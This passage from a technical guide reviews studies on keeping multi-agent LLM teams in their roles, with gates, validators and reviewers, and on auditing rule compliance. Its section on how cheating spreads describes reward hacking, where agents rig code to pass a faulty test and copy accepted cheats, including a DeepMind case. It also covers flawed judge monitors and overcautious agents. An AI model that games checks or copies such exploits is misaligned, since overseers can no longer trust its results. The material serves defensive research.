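The program first turns the message and its context into an embedding vector, much as in the role clarity matrix. It represents each role as a set of directions in the same space, built from the role's description and examples of messages that fit it. It then computes a "role-drift energy" from four measurements:

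| Component | What it measures | Weight | Stable turns | Drifted turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | The part of the vector outside the agent's own role | 1 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Leakage | The part that falls within other agents' roles | 1 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Speech acts | Actions such as approving or delegating that the role does not allow | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Contract | Forbidden things done and required things left out | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

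The last two columns are averages from a pilot study in which the researchers labelled turns as stable or drifted. Multiplying each value by its weight and adding the results gives the energy:

- Stable: 0.18 + 0.11 + 0.5 × 0.07 + 0.75 × 0.05 ≈ 0.36
- Drifted: 0.57 + 0.49 + 0.5 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.31 ≈ 1.47

The first two components, deviation and leakage, are squared lengths. For example, if a team has only a reviewer and an analyst, and their roles point in perpendicular directions, a reviewer's message might have the vector (0.6, 0.8), with 0.6 in the reviewer's direction and 0.8 in the analyst's. Deviation and leakage are then both 0.8² = 0.64, because the part outside the reviewer's role is the part inside the analyst's, so the same overstep counts twice. With more roles, the two measures can differ, but they were still strongly correlated in the pilot, at 0.76.

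ATC next computes a target vector within the agent's own role, keeping it as close as possible to the original message while penalizing any remaining leakage. In the example, the target is (0.6, 0). A model then rewrites the message to fit the role, and the program measures the new version's energy. In one case, an executor wrote, "I will update the shared memory to mark this request as approved." In the rewritten message, the executor said it could respond only after another agent had updated the memory and the reviewer had confirmed the approval.

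This is a weaker safeguard than a container. In the published procedure, the program releases the rewritten message whatever its new energy is, so a failed rewrite still reaches the team. Rewriting the message also doesn't undo any tool call the executor has already made.

Maliha and colleagues compared ATC with teams that had the same role prompts and tools but no such control. The table gives the results for their hardest setting, twelve agents from at least five model families:

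| Test | Task score, prompts only | Task score, ATC | Turns in role, prompts only | Turns in role, ATC | Energy, prompts only | Energy, ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntCollabBench (company workflows) | 59.2 | 76.4 | 67.4% | 93.5% | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| MultiAgentBench (general teamwork) | 53.6 | 71.1 | 65.9% | 92.8% | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 30.7 | 44.2 | 64.1% | 91.2% | 0.45 | 0.15 |

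The lower energy is weak evidence because ATC is designed to reduce the quantity that the last two columns measure. ATC also uses the same encoder and classifiers to correct messages and to score the result. The count of turns in role is somewhat more independent because a separate automated judge does the counting. The task scores are the best evidence because they don't depend on how ATC defines a role.

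On those scores, ATC beat every alternative the researchers tested. A fixed workflow, which sets the order in which agents communicate but leaves their messages alone, scored 66.8 on the company workflows, about halfway between the other two methods. The gain from ATC grew when the researchers deliberately confused the roles by asking an agent to do another agent's job. In those tests, the success rate was 42.5% with prompts alone and 70.8% with ATC.

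If these results hold up, they are the strongest evidence that enforcing roles improves a team's work. But several of the numbers are hard to reconcile:

- ATC without the rewriting step still scored 69.7 on the company workflows, although rewriting is the only way it changes a message. A version described as having no correction scored 59.2.
- ATC rewrites every message, which should roughly double the number of model calls, but the calls per task rose only from 12.4 to 15.2.
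- In a team of ten identical models with prompts alone, the average energy over all turns was 0.34. That is below the pilot's average for stable turns, even though the judge found 27.4% of the turns out of role. Maliha and colleagues do warn that the pilot averages set no limits for the later results.

An independent replication would be more useful here than further tests by the same group. Excessive enforcement also has drawbacks. When the researchers raised the penalty for leakage to four times the chosen value, the task score fell from 76.4 to 73.6, and harmful changes to legitimate messages rose from 5.6% to 18.4% of audited cases.

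### Replacing the agent's own code with validated tools

By far the largest reported gain from restricting agents comes from hydrology. *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?* (Zhou, Qian and Leung, 2026) addresses silent failures, in which an analysis runs without an error but produces a plausible, wrong figure. Their system, ESFlow, restricts the model to assembling an analysis from ready-made modules.

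Kuznetsov and colleagues describe a comparison on seven tasks, where a result counted as correct only if it matched an expert-checked reference bit for bit. Agents that wrote their own analysis code solved about 5% of the tasks on the first attempt. The same models solved 82% when they could use only a catalogue of validated tools.

In one failure, an agent analysing the water balance of large river basins did not weight each grid cell by the fraction of it that is land, which is necessary because coastal cells are partly sea. Its result looked plausible and was within a few percent of the correct one. The agent had received the same data descriptions as the agents with tools, and its script located the variable for cell area, but nothing required it to use that information, whereas a validated tool always applies the weighting.

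For the revenue team, the equivalent is a function that adds up the known quarters but doesn't return a yearly total if any quarter is missing. Because only this function produces totals, the check applies even when the analyst overlooks the rule in its prompt.

The jump from 5% to 82% probably overstates what such a function would achieve. Computers round off decimal numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Bit-for-bit grading may therefore have failed some correct analyses that the agents wrote themselves, while favouring any tool that calculates the same way as the reference. The restricted agents also received code that experts had already checked, so offering the tools without making them compulsory might have produced much of the improvement. Kuznetsov and colleagues caution that the size of the effect comes from a single study.

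Validated tools also can't ensure that an agent uses them on the right data. A function that adds rows correctly will still return a wrong total if the analyst passes it last year's table. *TerraBench* (2026) tests agents on 403 tasks that combine weather data, satellite images and simulations. All the models were much better at using tools than at producing correct final answers. According to Kuznetsov and colleagues, more than 84% of the numerical results fell outside the permitted margin of error, and wrong tool arguments, such as the region or period, were a main cause.

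### Gates that blocked the wrong writes

An enforced check can also fail because it misjudges the case. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) used tau2-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. The agent can change bookings and orders in a database, but it must refuse changes that a written policy forbids. It might break the policy by, for example, cancelling a reservation that is not eligible for cancellation.

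Im ran 90 tasks with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, both old models, for a total of 2,160 conversations. A gate between the agent and the database checked each proposed change. The gate was itself a call to GPT-4.1 mini, which received the policy and a digest of the conversation. There were four conditions:

| Condition | What happens after the gate objects |
|---|---|
| No gate | Not applicable |
| Verification | The program records the objection and makes the change anyway |
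| Correction | The agent revises its request up to twice, then the last version goes through |
| Safe termination | As above, but the program blocks a request that still fails and ends the conversation |

Only the last condition enforces anything. Without a gate, the agents made a forbidden change in 60 of 540 conversations (11.1%). Nearly all of these involved the airline, where the rate was 19.3%, compared with 0.8% for the shop. The paired results imply that full enforcement reduced the total only from 60 to 54. None of the differences was significant after correcting for the number of tests.

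In the shop, enforcement may have worsened outcomes. With GPT-4.1, 17 conversations ended correctly without a gate but incorrectly with full enforcement, while the reverse happened in only 4. This difference was not significant after correction either, but a fault found in the traces could explain it.

The digest included only the first 800 characters of each message. In one conversation, a customer asked for a legitimate change to an order. The order's status, which showed that the change was allowed, began at character 950 of a tool result, so it was missing from the digest. The gate rejected the request five times, the last four on the grounds that the status was unconfirmed, and the program then blocked the change. In another conversation, the digest grew too long, so the program dropped the older messages, including the one in which the customer had proved their identity. The gate then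 rejected the requests on the grounds that the customer had not been authenticated.

Messages from the shop's tools were longer than the airline's, and 59.4% of them exceeded the limit. Im confirmed the fault in these two conversations but did not repair the gate and rerun the experiment. The study therefore shows that this gate didn't help, but does not show whether a gate with complete evidence would.

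Im also compared ways of detecting the forbidden changes afterwards. Two people labelled 120 conversations and found 11 with a forbidden change, 55 that were fully correct, and 53 in which the agent made a wrong decision about changing the database. Several judge models then read the full transcripts, with and without the policy. A deterministic check compared only whether the task called for a change with whether the agent had made one.

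| Evaluator | Forbidden changes approved (of 11) | Wrong decisions caught (of 53) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Deterministic check | 0 | 24 | 2 |

The smaller judges approved almost everything. Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, still approved more than half of the forbidden changes. With the policy, it caught every forbidden change but also failed 40 of the 55 correct conversations. The GPT-4.1 mini judge was consistent but not accurate. It gave the same verdict twice in 98.2% of all conversations but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring in only 56.2%.

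The deterministic check's perfect score is unsurprising, because the check tests the same condition Im used to define a forbidden change, which is that the agent made a change when the task called for none. On the broader set of wrong decisions, the check missed 29 of 53, mostly cases in which a change was due but the agent made the wrong one. The check must also be given advance information about whether a change is due. The benchmark supplies this, but an airline would have to derive it from the fare, the date and other records.

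If code can derive the answer, though, the same comparison can run before the change instead of after it. A hook that looks up the fare class in the database doesn't depend on a digest or a model's assessment.

### When enforcement improves the result

Enforcement may improve results only where breaking the rule caused the failure. Another possible reading is that enforcement makes agents follow the rules without improving their results. TeamBench supports this second reading, because the reviewers stopped editing the code and the pass rate stayed about the same. The hydrology study contradicts it, and so do the task scores for ATC, if they are reliable.

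A rough formula makes the second reading more precise. Let *f* be the share of runs that fail because of a breach, *s* the share of those breaches that enforcement stops, and *r* the share of the stopped runs that then end correctly. Let *h* be the share of all runs that would have succeeded but fail because of the enforcement. The success rate then changes by

*f* × *s* × *r* − *h*.

Suppose 20 of every 100 revenue notes are wrong because the analyst invented a Q3 figure. If a check catches all 20, the analyst corrects 18, and the check ruins one good note, the success rate rises by 17 percentage points. *f* may be close to zero for the rule that bars the reviewer from editing. A reviewer that fixes a mistake breaks the rule but improves the note, so enforcing the rule could lower the success rate slightly.

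The formula predicts the TeamBench result if the reviewer's edits rarely caused failures, or if helpful and harmful edits cancelled out. In hydrology, the errors came from the agents' own code, so *f* was large and replacing the code removed their cause. In the airline conversations, a forbidden change made the outcome wrong by definition, and it happened in 19.3% of conversations without a gate. A gate could therefore have improved outcomes considerably, but it failed because *s* was small. In the shop, a gate could improve almost nothing, and any false rejection counted as a loss.

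The second reading therefore explains more of the evidence, as long as it also accounts for the accuracy of the check. But it is an after-the-fact explanation, and none of these experiments set out to vary how often a breach caused the failure. A direct test would enforce two rules separately in the same team, one whose breach makes the answer wrong and one whose breach usually doesn't, and compare the gains.

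A developer can estimate *f* before building anything by reading a sample of failed runs and counting how many failed because an agent broke the rule. If the count is near zero, enforcing the rule is unlikely to raise the pass rate much. Enforcement may still be worthwhile for another reason, such as ensuring that the published note is the one the validator checked. The value of that assurance depends on how many errors the validator and the reviewer catch.

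## Setting up validators and reviewers that catch errors

Kim and colleagues found that reviewers in TeamBench approved 49.4% of the failing work they judged, even though they could not edit it. Removing a reviewer's editing tool makes the reviewer independent of the agent that produced the work in only one respect. The reviewer may still read the same faulty copy of the data, run on the same model, or have no way to test the work.

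### Five kinds of independence

| Kind of independence | Example in the revenue team | What supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Different source of evidence | The validator looks up Q2 in the accounting system, not in the copy the analyst read | A separate route to the data |
| Separate context | The validator never sees the analyst's reasons for averaging | A new conversation and the `context` setting |
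| Different model | The validator runs on another company's model | The agent's model setting |
| No power to edit | The reviewer returns only a verdict | Tool permissions, and code that publishes the analyst's text |
| Objective test | A script compares each figure with its cell | Code |

A role prompt supplies none of the five. Telling an agent "You are an independent validator" doesn't change which table it reads or which model it runs on. The prompt can also ask the agent to consult the source and leave the note alone, but nothing outside the model enforces those rules.

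A role prompt does give the model a narrower job. *VeriHarness* (2026), which describes a system for checking long tasks, gives this as one reason a model can find errors in its own output. The other reasons include separate contexts, fresh lookups aimed at one doubtful claim, and checklists built from earlier failures. The validator's prompt could narrow the job to finding each quarter's cell and comparing the digits.

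A separate context may do little to improve a first review. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and had the model that wrote the originals look for the errors. The measure was F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6% and a review in the original session 27.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. A second review in the original session scored only 21.7%, so a developer who wants a second review is better off starting it in a new conversation.

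In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), one fresh-session review by the original model plus one by another company's model found 56.7% of the planted errors, against 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Adding a cheap outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, brought no improvement. Song also excluded one run because its records might not have been genuine model output, and the remaining same-model records also lack the raw output.

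A larger study points the same way. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 21 open models judge answers on nine benchmarks. They measured "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. Suppose 80% of the analyst's notes are correct and the validator accepts 95% of the correct ones and half of the wrong ones. The share of accepted notes that are correct is then

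0.80 × 0.95 / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.50) ≈ 88%,

a gain of 8 percentage points if the analyst redrafts until the validator accepts. If the validator accepted only a fifth of the wrong notes, the gain would be 15 points.

The gain was smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged answers from another model family. Models that solved the problems better were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found the same bias when models checked answers to questions about medical images. Every model tested was more likely to accept a wrong answer it had produced itself, even when the authorship was hidden.

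A validator that uses a different model is only partly independent of the agents it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Even so, giving the validator a different model is an easy improvement on CrewAI's default of one model for the whole team.

### FinVeriQA: a validator written in code

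Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *FinVeriQA*, built an assistant that answers questions about public companies. It divides the work among six agents:

| Agent | Job | What does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Loads the company's figures and filing passages | Code |
| Analysis | Computes changes and trends and writes them as numbered notes | Python |
| Classify | Labels passages positive, neutral or negative | Mistral-7B, a small language model |
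| Market | Fetches the current share price | Code |
| Viz | Draws charts | Code |
| Report | Writes the answer with citations | Mistral-7B, followed by a validator in code |

Four of these "agents" never call a language model. A separate small model, Laya, selects which of them to use for each question. Python does all the arithmetic because Mistral-7B got only 29 of 100 test calculations right.

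The report writer's prompt contains five rules, which the code enforces to very different degrees:

| Rule in the prompt | What the code checks |
|---|---|
| Use only the supplied facts | The numbers, but not claims in words |
| Cite the notes and passages by their IDs | That each cited ID exists |
| Copy numbers exactly | That each number appears in a note |
| Write three to six sentences | Nothing |
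| Give no investment advice | The question, which Laya screens before the writer runs, but not the answer |

The published algorithm is short:

```
valid(draft):
    every ID cited in draft belongs to a note or passage
    and every number in draft appears in a note

draft = write(notes, passages, conversation)
if valid(draft): return draft

draft = write(notes, passages, conversation)
if valid(draft): return draft

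return template(notes)
```

One note reads "Revenue FY2025 Q2: $7.10B, up 7.6% QoQ from FY2025 Q1 ($6.60B)". If its ID is N1, a draft that cites N1 for a 7.6% rise in revenue to $7.10 billion passes. A draft that rounds the increase to 8% fails because no note contains that number.

If Mistral-7B's first draft fails, the model tries once more with the same prompt. The prompt doesn't include the reason for the rejection, so the retry works only if the model happens to write something different. If the second draft also fails, the code fills in a template from the notes. The template step is worth copying because it ensures that a rejected draft never reaches the reader.

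A draft with no citations passes the printed condition because it contains no ID that could fail the test. The paper says the code rejects missing citations, so the actual program may be stricter.

### AMD's figures under NVIDIA's name

On 6 November 2026, the researchers asked the running system how NVIDIA's revenue and margins had changed in the last quarter. Laya chose the right route with a confidence of 0.87. The answer said that NVIDIA's revenue had increased significantly. Every number in the answer matched a note, and the validator accepted the first draft.

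The figures came from a sample file about AMD, which the data agent loaded because the developers had not yet connected it to real filings on this route. Python correctly computed the changes from the sample figures. A question about Alphabet also produced an answer from the AMD file. In the NVIDIA answer, only the chart was labeled "sample data". Its text also ignored the question about margins and cited a passage as the source of a sentence it didn't contain.

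The validator compared the draft with the notes, as it was written to do, but nothing compared the notes with the question. The two live questions show that a figure can pass an exact check and still be about the wrong company, though they can't show how often this happens. Zhu and colleagues found the same kind of error in NumTrace, where the numbers were right but belonged to the wrong thing.

Rajpurohit and colleagues propose three further checks: that each note concerns the company in the question, that each cited passage supports the sentence citing it, and that the answer covers every part of the question. Code can do the first check by comparing two stock symbols. The revenue team needs a similar check, because last year's table would pass every test in its guardrail. The table should include the company's name, the year and the unit, and the program should compare them with the request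 before the analyst starts.

### When every agent reads the same wrong figure

Rajpurohit and colleagues ran a controlled test of how much a different source of evidence matters, using questions about company filings. They took the passage containing the answer and replaced the key figure with a plausible wrong one within 27% of the original. The model answered from the altered passage, and two checks then looked for the answer's figure. The shared-evidence check searched the passage the model had read, as FinVeriQA's validator does with its notes, while the independent check searched the original passage.

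With Mistral-7B, the shared-evidence check caught 35% of the errors and the independent check caught 77%. With DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small model that reasons before it answers, the rates were 68% and 90%.

The reported counts also reveal which errors each check caught:

| Where the answer's figure appears | Mistral-7B (60 answers) | DeepSeek-R1-8B (40 answers) | Shared-evidence check | Independent check |
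|---|---|---|---|---|
| In neither version of the passage | 21 | 27 | Caught | Caught |
| Only in the altered version | 25 | 9 | Missed | Caught |
| In both versions | 14 | 4 | Missed | Missed |

The middle row contains the answers that repeated the planted figure. The shared-evidence check caught none of them and couldn't have, because the wrong figure was in the text it searched. It caught only answers whose figure appeared nowhere in that text, such as copying errors. DeepSeek's rate was higher because its answers contained more of these unmatched figures, so the higher rate doesn't mean that reasoning protected it from bad data.

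The bottom row shows the limit of the independent check. Most of these answers gave a figure that was in the passage but did not answer the question, so catching them would also require a binding check.

The 77% and 90% are upper limits for this method, because the researchers already knew which passage held the true figure, while a working system would have to find that passage. The models and samples were also small, and the program matched numbers only roughly.

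Asking several agents doesn't solve the problem either. Mistral-7B answered each question five times, and its answers agreed with one another 55% of the time when it was given the original passages and 59% of the time when it was given the altered ones. Three validators that read the same table can outvote a copying error, but if a cell in the table is wrong, they will all confirm it.

Suppose the script that loads the revenue table turns 126 into 162. The analyst, the validator and the Python guardrail all receive 162, so the note passes. A second query to the accounting system would expose the error if it bypassed that script. If there is no other way to get the data, a person can compare the loaded table with the original once, before any agent runs.

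### What model reviewers miss

Code can't judge every sentence, so most teams also have a model review the work. Of the agent-team failures that Cemri and colleagues classified, 8.2% came from missing or incomplete verification and 9.1% from incorrect verification. Many of the reviewers checked only superficially, even when their prompts asked for thorough checks. For example, a chess program passed ChatDev's review because the code compiled, although no agent had tested it against the rules of chess.

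Cemri and colleagues changed ChatDev so that work went back for revision until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that it satisfied every review. This raised success on 32 tasks from 25.0% to 40.6%, while better prompts raised it to 34.4%. The new process therefore solved five more tasks than the original and two more than the better prompts. The paper attributes the gain to checking the high-level goal in one place and to the new loop in another, so it is hard to know which one to copy.

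A reviewer can also flag too many errors. In *PROBE* (2026), a model judged whether agents had broken four written policies. It reported violations in 77% of 207 cases, while people found them in 20%. It missed 4 real violations and raised 121 false alarms. A team with such a reviewer would spend most of its revisions on correct work, and the people handling its objections would soon learn to ignore them.

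### Whether a senior agent weighs what it receives

A reviewer at the end of a chain often judges other agents' reports as well as the work itself. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this by running eight models through 12,392 episodes modelled on three real institutions. The subordinates' material was written in advance, with a problem built in. One version of the prompt gave only the role and the task, and the other added a list of duties.

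| Senior role | Duty | Built-in problem | Failures, role only | Failures, duties listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair at a scientific conference | Weigh arguments instead of counting votes | Three vague reviews oppose one detailed review | 48% of decisions followed the vague majority | 28% |
| Supreme Court judge | Verify claims against the record | A lawyer misstates one procedural fact | 2.9% of rulings repeated the error (both prompts combined) | |
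| Chair of a parliamentary inquiry | Report evidence with its limits | Two witnesses each attach two limitations to a claim | 47% of cited claims lost both limitations | 33% |

The judges did well on a fact they could look up. But these were real cases, so the models may have remembered the facts instead of checking them.

Models that read only the paper disagreed with the conference's real decision 31% of the time. The vague majority always argued against that decision, so the reviews account for only about 17 points of the 48%. They added nothing for Claude Opus 5 and 47 points for GLM-5.3. Removing the numerical scores barely changed the results, so the text of the reviews was enough to sway the models' decisions. In a smaller test, the share that followed the majority rose from 28% with two reviews against one to 62% with four against one.

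A second approver that reads the first one's verdict is a poor safeguard. At the conference, an area chair wrote a recommendation, and a program chair made the final decision after seeing that recommendation and the same paper and reviews. Without the list of duties, the program chair agreed with the area chair in 933 of 944 cases. When explicitly instructed to override recommendations that merely counted votes, it still agreed in 891 of 939.

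The figure for lost limitations is less certain. When three people labelled a sample, their estimates ranged from 14% to 85% because they disagreed about what counted as preserving a limitation. The improvement from listing the duties is better supported, since it also appeared among claims that the same model cited under both prompts.

Listing duties takes little effort and is worth doing, but when three detailed reviews supported the conference's real decision, the list reduced how often the chairs followed them from 99% to 91%. For the revenue team, having the program print "Q3 missing" beside the partial total is more reliable, because no agent then has to relay the limitation.

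### How cheating spreads, even after a rejection

Agents can also learn from each other how to get past a check. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means earning a pass by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions told agents not to treat test inputs specially, and to write ABORT and explain if the task was impossible. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

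In the team experiments, agents could open a file with their teammates' earlier code, usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected". The figures below come from several experiments with the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
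| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged | 34% |

The reviewer in the last row approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat and its verdict went on to cheat. In another experiment, where a program assigned the labels, most agents copied a cheat labelled "rejected".

Vaid offers two explanations. The first is that agents treat an "accepted" label as permission, which would explain why changing only the label changed the result so much. The second is that the record gave agents a method. Every honest program failed the faulty test, and agents could see from the cheat what code would pass. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission, but agents can still see the code in the record.

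In new teams, where the empty record gave no example of cheating, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence.

Warnings helped mainly when they came before the record labelled a cheat as accepted. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one labelled as accepted. Handing the work to a new agent also helped. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% rate among agents that had never seen a cheat.

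Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a finance team would encounter such cheating.

The mechanism also occurs outside such experiments. In a Google DeepMind project where 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical problems, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones. Import AI (2026) quotes DeepMind's account that the exploit spread within 27 minutes and the agents "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

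### Who should see a review

For the revenue team, a draft with an invented Q3 figure is the equivalent of a cheat. If the reviewer once approves such a note and the program saves it as an example, next year's analyst will find a worked method for filling a gap, with a mark of approval on it. Four changes to what the agents see would reduce this risk:

- **Return a rejected draft only to its author.** Other agents and any shared memory should receive only the version that passed. Vaid didn't test whether removing rejected work stops the spread, but an agent can't copy a draft it never sees.
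- **Don't describe the check as the goal.** The analyst needs the rule that missing values stay missing. It doesn't need a promise that any note will pass if its numbers match the list.
- **Keep reviewers apart.** Each should receive the table and the draft, but not another reviewer's verdict. The program can then compare the verdicts. In an earlier pilot that Song describes, reviewers later in a chain could see the earlier conclusions and did nothing but confirm them.
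- **Delete approved work that turns out to be wrong.** Adding a correction beside it leaves the method available, and most agents in Vaid's experiment still copied a cheat after the audit notice.

Hiding each analyst's reviews from the others prevents them from learning from one another's mistakes. The developer can still pass on a lesson as a rule, such as "write 'missing' when a cell is empty", without including the draft that broke it.

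### What to give to code, a model and a person

Code should first check everything that has a definite answer. For the revenue note, these are the Python guardrail's existing checks and a new check that the table belongs to the right company and year. *ProvenanceTrace* (Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) describes one way to divide the work. Its system splits an answer into single claims, checks the value, unit and scale of numerical claims, and compares the meaning of other claims with the evidence. The paper presents a proof of concept and doesn't compare it with other methods, so it shows only that the division is practical.

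Some rules that seem to require judgment can be broken into events. Im found that no evaluator judged policy compliance on the airline and shop tasks better than a rule that always answered "compliant", and recommends turning each clause of a policy into a test on the trace. For example, "Handle the source data responsibly" could become a test that no agent wrote to the source file.

A model reviewer should check the claims that code doesn't, which are mostly claims in words, such as "revenue rose every quarter". It should run in a new conversation on a strong model from another developer, and receive the source table, the draft and one question about each sentence. For every objection, it should quote the sentence and name the table cell that contradicts it, or the cell that is needed to support it but is missing. Code can then discard objections that quote sentences not in the draft. The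 reviewer's approval should never override a rejection by the code.

A person should decide any question for which the team has no independent evidence. The most important is whether the source itself is right, because an agent that reads only the table can't check that. A person should also settle disagreements between reviewers and approve anything the team can't undo. The program should show the agents' verdicts only after the person has recorded a decision, because seeing a verdict first can influence people too.

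## Testing whether a team follows its rules

The revenue team now has a number check, a reviewer and a person who approves the note, but none of these measures how often an invented figure still gets through. The developer can measure this with an audit by running the team on cases with known correct answers, including some that push an agent toward breaking a rule, and counting the breaches. The revenue team's counts, rates and costs below are illustrative.

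### Turning rules into tests on the trace

The tests have to run on the trace because the finished note is not enough evidence. *PROBE* gives the example of an agent that changes a record before the user has confirmed the change, which the final answer may not reveal.

HarnessAudit (Liu et al.) hides the scoring rules from the agents and loads them only after the run ends. It takes its evidence from logs and the state of the database, not from the agents' own reports. The revenue team should likewise see only its usual prompts during a test.

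Each test should check both the analyst's first draft, which shows how the agent behaves, and the published note, which shows what reaches a reader. The tests shouldn't reuse the guardrail's code, because they would then fail to count any figure the guardrail can't read, such as one written out in words.

The audit also needs to test whether the team did its job, because an empty note breaks none of the five rules. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, because leaving the database unchanged was enough to pass those tasks. A revenue note should count as a success only if it follows the rules and contains every known quarter.

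### Planting temptations

| Planted condition | What the team receives | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| None | A complete table | A correct note that the team fails to publish |
| Missing value | An empty cell for Q3 | A number for Q3, or a yearly total |
| Late row | A Q3 value of 131, published on 12 November, after the cutoff | 131, or 518, the total it makes possible |
| Corrupted figure | 162 for Q2, where the original has 126 | 162 in the published note |
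| Unneeded tool | A tool that lets the reviewer edit the note | A call to that tool |

Unusual values help identify the source of a breach. If 131 appears in a draft, the analyst used the late row. If 133.5 appears, the analyst probably averaged the neighbouring quarters. The companies, amounts and affected quarter should vary from case to case.

The results need a separate column for the corrupted figure. An analyst that copies 162 has followed every rule, so if the team publishes 162, its checks have failed.

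Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, also make tools fail on purpose and reword instructions without changing their meaning. A table that fails to load would be a good addition here, because the analyst might respond by inventing all four figures.

The answer key also needs checking. According to *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026), experts found labelling errors in 52.8% of the questions in BIRD Mini-Dev, a database question set, and correcting the labels changed the ranking of the agents.

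### Three versions of the same team

The developer runs every case with three versions of the team: one without the rule, one with the rule stated in the prompt, and one with the same prompt plus the code check. Everything else stays the same, including the model and the framework version.

Here are illustrative results for 200 different tables, each with one missing quarter. For simplicity, these runs leave out the reviewer.

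| Version | Breach in the first draft | Breach in the published note |
|---|---|---|
| Rule absent | 90 (45%) | 90 (45%) |
| Prompt-only | 10 (5%) | 10 (5%) |
| Enforced | 10 (5%) | 1 (0.5%) |

The sentence in the prompt prevented 80 breaches and the check stopped 9 more. The developer needs the first version to tell whether the sentence had any effect, because some models would rarely fill the gap even without it. The middle column also shows that the check only kept bad drafts from being published and didn't make the analyst more likely to follow the rule.

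Rules can also make agents worse at their work. In *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026), adding a set of safety rules to the system prompt lowered task scores by an average of 5% across three models. The complete tables reveal this problem when, for example, an overcautious analyst reports a quarter as missing although the table has a value for it.

### What a count can prove

If a better prompt produces no breaches in 200 runs, the true breach rate may still be above zero. If the runs are independent and each has a probability *r* of a breach, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *r*)²⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *r* is 1.5%. A clean result therefore rules out rates much above 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence, but not lower ones. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives the approximate upper limit, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

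The textbook margin of error is no help here, because with no breaches it comes out as exactly zero. For small tests, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend alternatives that include the Wilson interval. With an observed rate *p*, *n* runs and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

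For 10 breaches in 200 runs, the interval is 2.7% to 9.0%. For 1 breach in 200, it is 0.1% to 2.8%.

These two intervals overlap slightly, but that is the wrong way to compare the prompt-only and enforced versions, because both worked on the same tables. A paired comparison looks only at the tables where they differed. Suppose 10 tables led to a published breach only with the prompt-only version, and 1 only with the enforced version. If the versions were equally good, each of these 11 tables would be a fair coin toss, and the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction would be

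2 × (1 + 11) / 2¹¹ ≈ 1.2%.

This is the exact form of McNemar's test. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends a less conservative variant, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 0.6%. Chance is an unlikely explanation under either version.

The size of the improvement matters more than the test. Arawjo recommends calculating its confidence interval with the Bonett–Price method, which adds 1 to each of the two counts and 2 to the number of tables. This gives an estimated reduction of (11 − 2)/202, or 4.5 percentage points, with an interval from 1.0 to 7.9. The check clearly helps, but 200 tables are too few to tell whether it helps a little or a lot.

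### Steps, runs and pass^k

An agent's compliance rate per step can look much better than its rate per run. If an agent complies with a rule in 99% of steps and the steps are independent, only about 60% of 50-step runs (0.99⁵⁰) will have no breach. For 99% of those runs to have no breach, the agent would need to comply in about 99.98% of steps.

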